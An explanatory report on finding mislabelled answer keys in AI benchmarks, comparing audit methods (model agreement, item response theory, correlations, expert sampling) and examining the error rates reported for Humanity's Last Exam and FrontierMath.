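Precision and recall measure how well a method finds errors. Precision is the share of flagged items that are flawed, and recall is the share of all flawed items that the method flags. If a dataset has 80 flawed items and an audit flags 50 items, 40 of them correctly, the audit's precision is 80% and its recall is 50%.

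Raising one usually lowers the other. Guo (2026) measured this in *Hard or Mislabeled?* using ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. People had already relabelled the 50,000 images in its validation set and found that 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. Guo then checked how many of the wrong labels were on images that classifiers (programs that name the object in a picture) had failed.

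| Images flagged | Share of all images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that one classifier got wrong | 25% | 28% | About 63% |
| Those that all 66 classifiers got wrong | 3.8% | 61% | About 21% |

The recall figures follow from the others: multiply the share of images flagged by the precision, and divide by the overall error rate.

### Expert review of a random sample

In a sample audit, reviewers draw items at random, check each one against a written list of flaws, and look up sources where they can. The share of flawed items in the sample is an estimate of the share in the whole dataset. Gema and colleagues audited MMLU in roughly this way, with 100 items from each subject.

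The size of the sample limits recall, because reviewers can't find errors in items they never read. The 5,700 MMLU items contained about 340 of the estimated 900 flawed items in the full test set. Even if the reviewers found all 340, their recall was only about 37%. A sample audit is therefore better for measuring the error rate than for removing the errors.

The estimate also depends on the luck of the draw. Suppose reviewers find 6 flawed items in a random sample of 100. A 95% interval includes every true rate p for which a result of 6% would be within 1.96 standard errors:

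|0.06 − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p) / 100).

Solving this for p gives a range of roughly 3% to 12%, called the Wilson interval. In a dataset the size of MMLU, that means anywhere from about 400 to more than 1,700 flawed items. With 60 flawed items in a sample of 1,000, the range narrows to 4.7%–7.6%.

A common shortcut for the interval is the observed error rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For 6 flawed items in 100, this gives 1.3% to 10.7%. The shortcut works badly when flaws are rare. If reviewers found no flaws in 100 items, it would give an error rate of exactly zero, while the Wilson interval would extend to 3.7%.

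### Agreement between reviewers

Reviewers make mistakes too, so careful audits have at least two people check the same items independently. The share of items on which they agree can be misleading, because most items are sound and two careless reviewers who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two reviewers each flag 6 of 100 items, but only 3 of these are the same. They agree on 94 items, which sounds excellent. Two people who each flagged 6% of items at random would agree on 88.7%, however, so kappa is only 0.47.

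The correction matters less when the verdicts are evenly split. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), two people judged whether models had answered correctly in 400 conversations about images. They agreed on 97.5%, which gives a kappa of 0.95. If each had given one of the two verdicts only 6% of the time, the same agreement would have given a kappa of 0.78. Three language models that graded short English answers for *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) agreed with each other on 92.8% to 96.4% of the answers, but their kappas were between 0.773 and 0.897.

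Even large human audits can disagree about which items are wrong. Two projects relabelled ImageNet's validation images, and according to Guo they agreed on whether the original label was right for 86% of the images. One project found 11.1% of the labels wrong and the other 15.7%. These figures imply a chance-corrected agreement (kappa) of about 0.4, and that fewer than a third of the labels rejected by at least one project were rejected by both. Part of the disagreement is probably due to the projects' methods, since one had people mark every object from scratch and the other asked them to accept or reject suggestions from models.

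Reviewers can also miss errors. Guo had one annotator label images from ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult photographs, without seeing the original labels. From this, Guo estimated that 41% of the original labels in one part of the set were wrong, then raised the estimate to 57% to allow for errors the annotator had missed.

To show that an audit found most of a dataset's errors, experts need to check a random sample of the items it did not flag. Suppose an audit of 1,000 items flags 50, and experts confirm that 40 of them are flawed. The experts then check a random 100 of the 950 unflagged items and find 2 more flaws. This suggests that the audit missed about 19 flaws, so its recall was about 68%. But the Wilson interval for 2 in 100 runs from 0.5% to 7%, so the recall could be from about 37% to 89%. Precision is much easier to measure than recall, and audits report it more often.

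### When all the models disagree with the key

Researchers can search a whole dataset for errors with less manual work by using several models. They run the models on every item and list those where all the models give the same answer, but it differs from the key. People then need to check only the listed items.

Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder used agreement between models to look for wrong answer keys in MMLU in a preprint of 1 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). They gave 5,406 questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve models gave the same answer and it differed from the key. Yue and Vance could determine whether the key was right for 63 of these questions, and it was wrong for all 63. At least 91% of the 69 disputed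 keys were therefore wrong.

One question is about what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone in the United States buys an entertainment system made in China. The answer marked correct is that both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is right, because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports.

When a key is wrong, the models' shared answer may be wrong too, so automatically replacing the key with that answer doesn't always fix the question. The shared answer was correct in 61 of the 63 cases. Of the other two, one had no fully correct option, and in the second, experts chose an option that neither the key nor the models had given.

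The method's recall was much lower than its precision. The twelve models unanimously rejected only 34 of the 85 wrong keys that Gema and colleagues' expert review had already corrected, so the method would have missed the other 51 (60%). Adding the 29 wrong keys that Yue and Vance identified would raise recall to 63 out of 114, or 55%, but this figure is too high because the method itself found those 29.

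Recall is low partly because one model giving a different answer keeps an item off the list. If twelve models each answered correctly 93% of the time and their mistakes were independent, all twelve would be right on only 42% of items. One model might also have memorised the wrong key from its training data, and models tend to give different answers to items with unclear wording.

Relaxing the rule finds more errors but also produces more false alarms. In the cybersecurity audit by Berriche and colleagues, which flagged items when only half of the models agreed on an answer other than the key, fewer than a quarter of the checked keys were wrong. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports a rate in between. Twelve models all missed 107 questions in a medical exam set, and on 94 of these at least eight chose the same answer. An auditing model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged 59 of the 94 questions (63%) to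 have a flaw, such as a wrong or outdated key or a second answer that was just as defensible.

To reduce the risk of leading the auditor, this audit mixed the suspicious questions with others, including 60 that all twelve models had solved, and hid the models' answers. The auditor chose its own answer before it judged the published key. A second reviewer, also a model, was then told to defend the key, and a flag counted only if this reviewer rejected the key too. Of the 136 initial flags across all 612 audited questions, 125 met this condition.

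### Why medical models agreed on wrong answers

*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, October 2026) seems to contradict the MMLU result. It studied a medical question-answering system that draws eight answers to each question and checks whether they match. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the eight answers agreed immediately on 746 questions, and 100 of these unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On MedXpertQA, a harder set written for experts, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

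The two studies measured different things. The 13.4% is the share of all unanimous answers that differ from the key, with the key treated as always right. Yue and Vance looked only at unanimous answers that differed from the key and measured how often the key was wrong. Some of the 100 medical answers counted as wrong may therefore be correct. The number is unknown because the medical study didn't check its keys.

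The unanimity in the medical study was also weaker evidence because all eight answers came from the same model, Qwen3-8B, which has only 8 billion parameters. If that model has learned something false, it will probably repeat it eight times. Yue and Vance's twelve models came from three companies, so they were less likely to share a mistake, although some of their training data probably overlapped.

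Precision also depends on how difficult the questions are. Suppose 2% of a dataset's keys are wrong, and a group of models unanimously rejects 40% of these. Precision is 94% if the models also unanimously reject one sound key in 2,000, but only 14% if they reject one in 20, which could easily happen on questions far too hard for them. Yue and Vance's models unanimously rejected at most six sound keys, or roughly one in 900. Precision as high as theirs is therefore much less likely on expert-level questions or with weaker models.

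Different models make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) examined three models on MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions about images. When two models were both wrong according to the answer key, they chose the same option in 64% to 74% of cases, compared with 26% to 27% if their answers were unrelated. Part of this overlap must come from wrong keys, because two models that both choose the right answer are then marked as making the same mistake. On 134 questions (8.9%), every model with a readable answer chose the same option and the key gave a different one. Nobody checked the keys for these questions, so it is not known how many are wrong.

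Opposing evidence can help show whether answers agree because they are correct or because they share a mistake. When the eight medical answers agreed, Wang, Wang and Yang had the system search for documents that contradicted the answer and then asked the question again. The majority answer changed in 14% to 26.5% of cases when it was wrong, depending on the benchmark, but in only 3.3% to 5.5% when it was correct. Telling the model to play devil's advocate without showing it any documents changed none of the 746 answers. The test could help auditors decide which flags to check first, but it left most of the wrong answers unchanged.

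### A curve that falls with ability

Statistical methods take into account which models missed an item as well as how many did. If strong models fail an item that weaker ones pass, the answer key is suspect. Land and Bikel based a test on this idea and applied it to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks contain preference items, in which a model picks the best of several responses. The other three are multiple-choice tests of mathematics and science.

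Errors can be found with the four-parameter item response theory (IRT) model, which gives each item a discrimination, a difficulty, a floor and a ceiling. The ceiling is the probability that an extremely strong model gives the answer in the key. It should be near 1 on a sound item, however hard the item is. It should be near 0 on an item with a wrong key, because the strongest models will choose the right answer and be marked wrong.

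The method has four steps:

1. **Remove items that carry no information.** Besides the items that every generative model answered identically, Land and Bikel dropped 137 where the models' most common answer was tied or unreadable. This left 19,164.
2. **Estimate the models' abilities.** For this they used only the 16,300 items on which models that did well on the rest of the same set also tended to do well, so that bad keys would not distort the ability scale. They fixed d at 1 and c at the level of random guessing.
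3. **Fit two curves to every item.** With the abilities fixed, the software finds the best values of a, b and c twice, first with d = 1 and then with d = 0. The first curve rises with ability and the second falls.
4. **Compare the fits.** An item's score is the log-likelihood of the falling curve minus that of the rising curve, averaged over the models. A positive score means that the falling curve fits better, and the item goes on the list for review.

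The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that a curve gives to the actual results, so a value closer to zero means a better fit. Suppose five equally weak models and five equally strong ones answer an item, and only three of the weak models match the key. A curve that can't fall fits best when it is flat at 30%, with an average log-likelihood of −0.61. A falling curve can give the weak models a 60% chance of matching the key and the strong ones almost none, with an average of −0.34. The item's score is the difference, +0.27. If three of the strong models and none of the weak ones had matched the key, the score would be −0.27, and the item would just look hard.

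Estimating d directly and flagging the items where it is low may be simpler, but it has two problems. Most of the estimates were almost exactly 1 and many others almost exactly 0, so they couldn't rank the items within each group. The fitting software also sometimes returned a poor solution. For one mislabelled item it estimated d at 0.73, which is not especially suspicious, while comparing the two curves correctly flagged the item.

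### How accurate the flags were

The method flagged 874 items. Among the 200 with the highest scores, 95% had wrong answer keys, excluding subjective items, where more than one answer is defensible. Of all 874 flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. That 3% amounts to about 550 items, so the method found only about 55% of all mislabelled or subjective items.

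One flagged item is about business etiquette in Japan. The response labeled as preferred says women should take the lead in business meetings, while the rejected response gives sensible advice about hierarchy and formal titles.

A much simpler method did nearly as well. Ranking the items by how often the ten best models disagreed with the key gave a precision of 91.5% in the top 200. Counting disagreement among all the models equally gave only 73.5%, so most of the benefit comes from giving more weight to the stronger models. The advantage of comparing curves also disappears when there are few models. The table shows precision among the 100 most suspicious items:

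| Models | Comparison of curves | Disagreement among the ten best |
|---|---|---|
| 114 | 98% | 89% |
| 57 | 97% | 88% |
| 29 | 90% | 86% |
| 15 | 85% | 85% |
| 7 | 71% | 75% |

These precision figures rely mainly on GPT-5.4, which judged whether each key was right after reading arguments from models on both sides. Land and Bikel reviewed the top flagged items themselves and found that GPT-5.4 identified many real failures but sometimes judged a key correct when "subjective" would have been more accurate. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models. Leaving it out of the table hardly changed the ranking of suspicious items, but this doesn't rule out errors that it shares with the other models.

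The researchers did not use GPT-5.4's verdicts for GPQA-Diamond because its graduate-level science questions are too hard to judge without expertise. They assumed that all its answer keys were right, so they counted the six flagged questions out of 165 as false alarms. The questions include wrong options designed to sound plausible. Weak models may choose at random and sometimes get the right answer, while stronger models all choose the same wrong option. Accuracy then falls as models get stronger, as it does when the key is wrong, so the response data can't distinguish the two cases. Nobody checked the six keys, so some of them could be wrong.

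The flagged items can also be evidence of what a model was trained on. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model trained to score other models' responses, agreed with the key on 78% of the flagged preference items, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have trained on data that overlapped with the benchmarks, although Land and Bikel couldn't check this. A model that has learned wrong keys makes them harder to find, because its answers match them.

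### Correlations between items

In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) look for similar patterns without fitting a separate curve to each item. They start from the common practice of summarising a model by its average score. If that score captures everything the results show about a model's ability, a single ability must explain the results, and every item must follow the one-parameter version of IRT, in which the chance of a correct answer rises with ability on every item.

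Now let X be 1 if a model answers an item correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let p(θ) be the chance of a correct answer at ability θ. For any two items j and k,

Cov(Xⱼ, Xₖ) = Cov(pⱼ(θ), pₖ(θ)) ≥ 0.

The equality follows from local independence, and the covariance can't be negative because both probabilities rise with ability. An item that correlates negatively with the rest of the test therefore breaks at least one of the assumptions. A wrong answer key is one possible reason, but a sound item can also correlate negatively if it draws on an ability that the rest of the test hardly measures.

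The method uses three signals: the item's average correlation with every other item, how its total covariance compares with the amount that chance would produce, and the correlation between results on the item and models' total scores. If the total scores of the ten models in the earlier example depended only on their group, this last correlation would be −0.65 for the suspicious item.

Truong, Tu and colleagues tested the signals on 997 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, 88 of which other researchers had already marked as invalid. The signals found flawed questions much faster than two simpler measures of disagreement between models. However, each signal found many errors near the top of its list and few further down, and the three signals missed different errors.

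In *Fantastic Bugs*, a study from Stanford's AIMS Lab, experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks. They confirmed 42 of the 50 flags (84%) on the benchmark with the highest confirmation rate. The response data cover 180 models and 21,905 items, according to the lab's page on the study.

The 84% can't be compared directly with Land and Bikel's 95%. People confirmed the errors behind the 84%, while a model judged most of the items behind the 95%. Precision is also usually highest at the very top of a list, and Land and Bikel's top 200 were about 1% of their items, whereas fifty questions are about 5% of a benchmark the size of GSM8K.

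| Method | Items flagged | Precision | Recall | Who judged the flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve models unanimous, MMLU | 69 | 91% to 100% | 40% | Researchers |
| At least 8 of 12 models agree, medical questions | 94 | 63% | Unknown | A model |
| Comparison of curves, seven benchmarks | 874 | 81%, including subjective items | About 55% | Mainly a model |
| Correlations, best of nine benchmarks | 50 | 84% | Unknown | Experts |

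A language model can check the flagged items before experts see them. In a trial described in Stanford AI Lab's summary of the work, OpenAI's o1 reviewed 100 GSM8K questions. Human reviewers found that about 30 were flawed, nearly all because of the grader, which might, for example, accept "4" but reject "$4.00". The summary gives o1's precision as 98%, but with only about 30 flawed questions, this is more likely the share of all 100 verdicts that were right. The result is encouraging, though noticing that two numbers are equal is easier than judging whether an expert's answer is wrong.

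### Models correcting the tests that rank them

If models decide which keys are wrong, their own mistakes can become part of the test, which then looks more trustworthy because it has been "corrected". Suppose an auditing model changes 20 keys in a 1,000-item dataset to match its own answers, and 5 of the original keys were right. The auditor's wrong answers to those 5 items now count as correct. If a rival model answered all 5 correctly, its answers now count as wrong, and the gap between the two scores shifts by 10 items, or one percentage point, in the auditor's favour.

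Using several models to find errors helps only if they don't all make the same mistake. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) tested five models on 59 questions about texts, such as EU laws, whose publishers had later corrected them. The models usually gave neither version, but when they gave one, it was the erroneous version 45% of the time. All five models gave the corrected version on six questions and the erroneous version on three. On one of those three, about an EU rule on plastics that touch food, the models answered that a safety test was optional, as in the original text, but the correction had made it mandatory.

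On those three questions, an audit based on model agreement would have rejected a correct answer key. The study chose questions where false information had been widely published, so a third is not a typical rate. But ordinary benchmarks also cover old laws, outdated medical advice and common misconceptions, the subjects where models are most likely to have learned the same mistake.

Model-based audits also tend to miss items where the answer key and the models are wrong in the same way, because they flag items where models disagree with the key. Correcting only the flagged errors raises scores. In *From Small to Large*, removing the flagged questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three percentage points. Much of this increase may be justified, but the audit would have found few of the errors that had wrongly raised scores.

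Human reviewers can find problems that models miss. Guo had one person label a sample from ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, and estimated that 10% of its labels were wrong. Two models found errors in only 4% and missed most of those the person had found. In Stanford's audit, a native Thai speaker reviewed exam questions and found some whose answers depended on Thai cultural norms, and others where text-recognition software had misread the Thai numeral for seven as a three.

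Human reviewers find more errors for the same effort when they check cases where grading models disagree. In *Composition, Not Conversation*, the majority verdict of eleven grading models matched the human verdict in 99.1% of conversations where all eleven agreed and 94.8% of conversations where they disagreed. But the models were unanimous in only about 111 of the 400 conversations, so the 99.1% reflects a single mismatch. Auditors should still check some unanimous cases, because looking only at disagreements would miss any mistake that all the models share.

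Outside evidence is the best protection against circularity, since a law, a textbook or an official correction doesn't depend on any model's answers, but someone still has to interpret it. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) draws on official Taiwanese exams, which sometimes repeat questions from earlier years. Software compared the official keys and flagged 27 groups of repeated questions with conflicting answers, but a manual check found only 2 real conflicts. Nine came from differences in spacing or punctuation, one from a change in the options, and one from a case description outside the question. The other 14 referred to figures, such as heart traces, that had changed between exams and were missing from the extracted text. The official keys to those 14 may all be right, but the questions still aren't a fair test for a model that receives only the text.

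## Why do the hardest datasets contain so many errors?

The hardest datasets tend to contain many errors because few people can check an expert-level answer, and each check can take hours. Another reason is that many dataset builders keep only the questions that current models get wrong. This filter tends to keep questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong.

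Two of the best-known hard datasets have high error rates. Auditors have disputed between 15% and 29% of the answers in Humanity's Last Exam, depending on the subjects they checked and what they counted. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the problems in its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath. Keeping only questions that models fail can explain much of the error rate in Humanity's Last Exam, but almost none of the rate in FrontierMath.

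### How a filter for hard questions collects wrong keys

Suppose experts write 10,000 draft questions and 5% of them are flawed. The builder gives the drafts to the best current models and throws out every question they answer correctly. The models miss 95% of the flawed drafts, because the key marks the right answer wrong. They match the key on the other 5% by luck, or because they make the same mistake as the author. The quality of the final dataset then depends on how many sound drafts the models miss:

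| Share of sound drafts that models miss | Flawed drafts kept | Sound drafts kept | Flawed share of the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 4,750 | 9% |
| 10% | 475 | 950 | 33% |
| 2% | 475 | 190 | 71% |

Bayes' rule gives the last column directly. If f is the flawed share of the drafts, u is the chance that models miss a flawed draft, and m is the chance that they miss a sound one, then

flawed share after filtering = fu / (fu + (1 − f)m).

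With f = 0.05, u = 0.95 and m = 0.1, this is 0.0475 / (0.0475 + 0.095), or one third.

The filter keeps 475 flawed questions in every row, but it keeps fewer sound ones when the models are stronger, because those models solve more of them. Filtering with stronger models therefore produces a dataset with a higher share of flawed questions, even if the authors make mistakes at the same rate.

Expert review after the filter helps, but it has to be very thorough. If reviewers catch half of the flawed questions and reject no sound ones, the flawed share falls from 33% to 20% in the second row and from 71% to 56% in the third. To bring the flawed share in the third row below 5%, they would have to catch about 98% of the flawed questions.

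The flaws that build up in this way are mostly ones that lower scores. If a grader accepts wrong answers, models will often pass the question, and the builder will throw it out. The same happens when the answer key contains a mistake that the models also make.

### How Humanity's Last Exam got its questions

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, created Humanity's Last Exam because models already scored close to the maximum on older tests such as MMLU. The exam has 2,500 questions in mathematics, science, the humanities and other fields. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe how they chose the questions.

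Experts around the world submitted questions for a share of a $500,000 prize pool. The best 50 questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

Several leading models answered each question before any person reviewed it. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

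These numbers allow an estimate of the filter's effect. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts were flawed and 95% of those passed the filter, about 3,300 of the 13,000 remaining questions would be flawed, or 26%. An error rate of only 3% to 6% among the attempts would produce a rate of 15% to 29% after the filter. The estimate is rough because contributors could reword a question and try again, so the attempts were not all separate questions. Rewording a question until the models fail may also introduce flaws, since a vague question is harder to answer than a clear one.

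People with graduate degrees in the relevant fields then reviewed the 13,000 questions in two rounds. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews, mainly to help its author improve it. In the second, organisers and reviewers picked the final questions from those with good ratings. Reviewers did not have to verify the full solution if that would take more than five minutes.

In five minutes, a reviewer can notice an unclear question or an answer that is easy to look up, but has far too little time to repeat a long derivation or search the literature on an unusual organism. The review could therefore have removed many badly written questions while leaving most of the wrong answer keys in place. The prizes also gave question writers more reason to write something that models would fail than to spend another day checking the answer.

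### Why the audits give different error rates

FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam in 2025. It combined an AI search of the literature with human review, and estimated that 29 ± 3.7% of the answers were wrong or misleading. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that passed its checks.

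The exam's makers then rechecked the answers themselves and reported an "expert disagreement rate", the share of questions whose answers their expert reviewers disputed. It was about 18% for a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, and 15.4% for the exam overall. The figure was 25% when a single reviewer's objection was enough to count a question as disputed. That is close to the bottom of FutureHouse's range, so the rule for counting objections could account for much of the gap between 18% and 29%.

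Phan and colleagues argue that disagreement at this level is normal for expert questions, especially in medicine. They also note that some questions draw on a contributor's own laboratory experience, which other experts may not find in any publication. This defence is reasonable when no published work addresses the answer, but weaker when published work contradicts it. If only the contributor can confirm an answer, readers cannot tell whether it is correct.

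The makers announced HLE-Rolling, a separate version of the exam that they plan to update with corrections and new questions. The original stays fixed, so older scores remain comparable. If 15.4% of the original's answer keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score only about 85% on it.

In February 2026, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger audit, covering all 2,500 questions. It kept 668 unchanged, revised 1,143, and marked 689 as uncertain. The unchanged questions make up 27% of the exam, but the audit doesn't show that only those are correct.

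A question could be placed in the revised group for a fault in its wording, its answer or its rationale, which is the question writer's worked solution. Models aren't given the rationale and the standard grader doesn't use it, so mistakes in it don't affect scores. Rationales were also the weakest part of the exam. Among the 1,832 questions that the auditors did not accept unchanged, more rationales were invalid than valid, while about half of the answers were fully valid. Many of the other changes fixed formatting, which accounted for 94.6% of the faults in question wording in computer science.

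The 689 questions labelled "uncertain" are not necessarily wrong. The auditors repaired questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they thought experts could settle the answer. They labelled questions in other fields uncertain if they couldn't confirm them. The number of uncertain questions therefore partly reflects how hard it is, even for a large team with time and money, to find someone who can check an expert's answer.

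| Audit | Questions | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Text-only chemistry and biology | Wrong or misleading answer, judged against published research | 29 ± 3.7% |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | Answer disputed by expert reviewers | About 18% |
| Phan and colleagues | All subjects | Answer disputed by expert reviewers | 15.4% |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | Any repair to the question, answer or rationale | 46% revised, plus 28% uncertain |

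An answer judged wrong can still be defensible. One question is about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a second, usually smaller model draft words for it to accept or reject. The question asks what share of the draft the main model would accept if the same model did both jobs. The original key was a little less than 1, because graphics chips round numbers differently in the two steps. The auditors changed it to exactly 1, which is what the theory predicts. The original answer describes what can happen on a chip, and the question would have been fine if it had specified the theory or the hardware.

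### Scores on the repaired questions

Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions before and after the repairs, and report average gains of 7 to 10 percentage points. The last two columns of the table cover only questions with a change to the wording or the answer:

| Model | Original exam | HLE-Verified | Repaired questions, before | Repaired questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
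| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

These scores can also be used to estimate the share of questions with a repair that could affect the results. A model's gain on all the text-only questions should equal its gain on the repaired ones multiplied by their share. Gemini 3 Pro gained 7.8 points overall and 29.9 on the repaired questions, which implies a share of 26%. Four of the other six models with published results give almost the same figure. So about a quarter of the text-only questions had a change to the wording or answer, while the revised group makes up 46% of the whole exam.

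Not every change affected how a response was marked. DeepSeek-V3.2's score rose by 11.5 points overall, so repairs turned a wrong mark into a right one on at least 11.5% of the questions. If the repairs are correct, the share of text-only questions with a flaw that matters is probably between 11.5% and 26%, not counting flaws in the uncertain group. The makers' own figure of 15.4% falls within that range.

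The results also provide a test of the selection effect. A question that got into the exam because its key was wrong didn't have to be difficult, so once the key is corrected, models should find it easier than a question that got in because they couldn't solve it. All seven models did score higher on the repaired questions than on HLE-Verified as a whole. Grok 4.1, for example, scored 43% on the repaired questions and 29% overall.

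This pattern could have other causes. HLE-Verified still contains the uncertain questions, and flaws in those would lower the overall scores. The auditors also used models to propose some repairs, so some new answers could be too close to the ones models tend to give, even though experts made the final decisions. The selection effect would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that the filter caused most of the errors.

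### How FrontierMath's error rate grew

FrontierMath is a set of original, mostly private mathematics problems written by professional mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist hours, and the hardest take days. Before the 2026 audit, it had 350 problems: 300 in Tiers 1–3, which range from undergraduate to early research level, and 50 research-level problems in Tier 4.

Expert mathematicians checked each problem in *FrontierMath* for correctness and ambiguity (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024). Answers had to be large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, so that a model had less than a 1% chance of guessing one. Epoch AI also arranged a second review of a random sample of problems, which still found errors in about 1 in 20.

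Later estimates were much higher:

| Date | Epoch AI's figure |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Errors in about 5% of a random sample |
| October 2025 | 7% as the original estimate, with known, uncorrected errors in 2% |
| May 2026 | Fatal errors flagged in about a third of problems |
| June 2026 | Errors in 42% of problems |

The October 2025 figures come from Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025). The May figure comes from a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, where Epoch AI said that an AI-assisted review was under way and that most of the flags seemed valid. People then checked the flags before Epoch AI released the corrected version.

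Epoch AI ultimately corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and removed five, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 and removed seven. The error rates were 43% in Tiers 1–3 and 38% in Tier 4, and 338 of the original 350 problems remain.

The audit undermines an earlier estimate of how hard the benchmark was. In October 2025, Epoch AI pooled all its test runs and found that models had solved 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 at least once. It estimated that even with many more runs, those models would solve less than 70%. Allowing for errors in 10% of the problems, it concluded that about 20% were sound but too hard for the models. The audit found errors in 43%, so flawed problems could in principle account for the entire 30% that the models were expected to leave unsolved.

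The errors also make older scores hard to interpret. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4 before the correction, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. If it failed every flawed problem, it solved about 87% of the sound ones in Tiers 1–3 and 61% in Tier 4. Those are upper limits, because a model can sometimes match the answer key on a flawed problem, for example if it happens to read ambiguous wording as intended.

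Leading models had saturated Tier 4 by September 2026, when OpenAI announced in *GPT‑6 Astra* that the model of that name had scored 98%, missing about one of the tier's 43 problems.

The score is also good evidence that the corrected keys are right. A guess has less than a 1% chance of matching the key, so when a model and a mathematician arrive at the same huge number, they have very probably both solved the problem. Having seen the answers could explain only part of the score. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, had the solutions to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in the old version, but a model can't reach 98% without also solving nearly all of the problems whose solutions OpenAI doesn't have.

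### Why filtering can't explain FrontierMath

Besiroglu and colleagues mention no rule that models had to fail a problem before it could enter FrontierMath, and such a rule would have barely changed the share of flawed problems. The best models solved less than 2% of the dataset at its launch, so the rule would have removed very few sound problems. For example, if 5% of the drafts had been flawed and models had failed 98% of the sound ones, about 5% of the remaining problems would still have been flawed.

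Most of the errors must therefore have been in the problems when their writers submitted them, and the reviewers missed them. If the 2024 sample had the same error rate as the later dataset, the second reviewers found only about one flawed problem in eight. They may have found a larger share, since Epoch AI added problems after 2024 and the 42% may include minor errors. But counting only fatal errors, the AI-assisted review still flagged about a third of the problems, several times the early estimates.

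Long solutions give an author many chances to make a mistake. If the author has a 2% chance of making one at each step of a 20-step solution, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. An answer that is hard to guess is also hard to check by eye. Most people would notice if an answer key gave the height of a building as three kilometres, but they couldn't tell that a 15-digit number was wrong just by looking at it.

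Reviewers who read a solution may also repeat the author's mistake. Solving the problem from scratch would avoid this, but it takes a specialist hours or days, and few specialists in the right area are available. According to the forum post *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle*, Epoch AI paid mathematicians roughly $300 to $1,000 to contribute problems. Paying a second mathematician $100 an hour for ten hours of work on a problem would match the highest of those payments.

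The timing of the discovery fits this explanation. When FrontierMath came out, models could solve almost none of it, so they couldn't help check it. By 2026 they could solve a large share, and comparing their answers with the official ones became a cheap way to check the whole dataset. The errors in a very hard benchmark may therefore be found only when models are close to saturating it. By the time Epoch AI released the corrected FrontierMath, people had been relying on the old scores for about a year and a half.

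Both datasets suffer from a shortage of people who can check answers. In Humanity's Last Exam, the filter made this problem worse by removing most of the sound questions and leaving the flawed ones. Reviewers then had five minutes per question to find the flaws.

### Ways to reduce the errors

The most direct remedy is to have a second expert solve each problem without seeing the author's answer, and to keep the problem only if the two answers match. Suppose the author's answer is wrong for 42% of the draft problems, and the second expert matches 70% of the correct answers but only 1% of the wrong ones, because the answers are hard to guess. About 1% of the remaining problems will then have wrong answers.

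Discarding every problem where a second solver's answer doesn't match the key works much less well when there are few possible answers. On yes-or-no questions, a solver who is right 70% of the time will match a wrong key 30% of the time, and the flawed share will fall only to 24%. Discarding every mismatch also removes the sound problems that the second solver couldn't do, which are likely to be the hardest. Having the author and the solver discuss each mismatch would be better, but it costs more.

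Builders could also pay for correctness, for example by giving an author half of the fee on submission and the rest when an independent solver confirms the answer. Rewards for finding errors afterwards are useful but don't seem to be enough. Epoch AI was already offering such rewards in 2024, but the 42% error rate became known only in 2026. One difficulty is that a private dataset has few readers who could claim a reward.

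Dataset builders who use models to filter questions can also use those test runs to decide which questions to review most closely. If several strong models fail a question by giving the same answer, the answer key deserves a careful check, as audits of finished datasets have shown. The question is more likely to be hard, or unclear, if the models all give different answers. Reviewers could spend five minutes on most questions and several hours on the suspicious ones.

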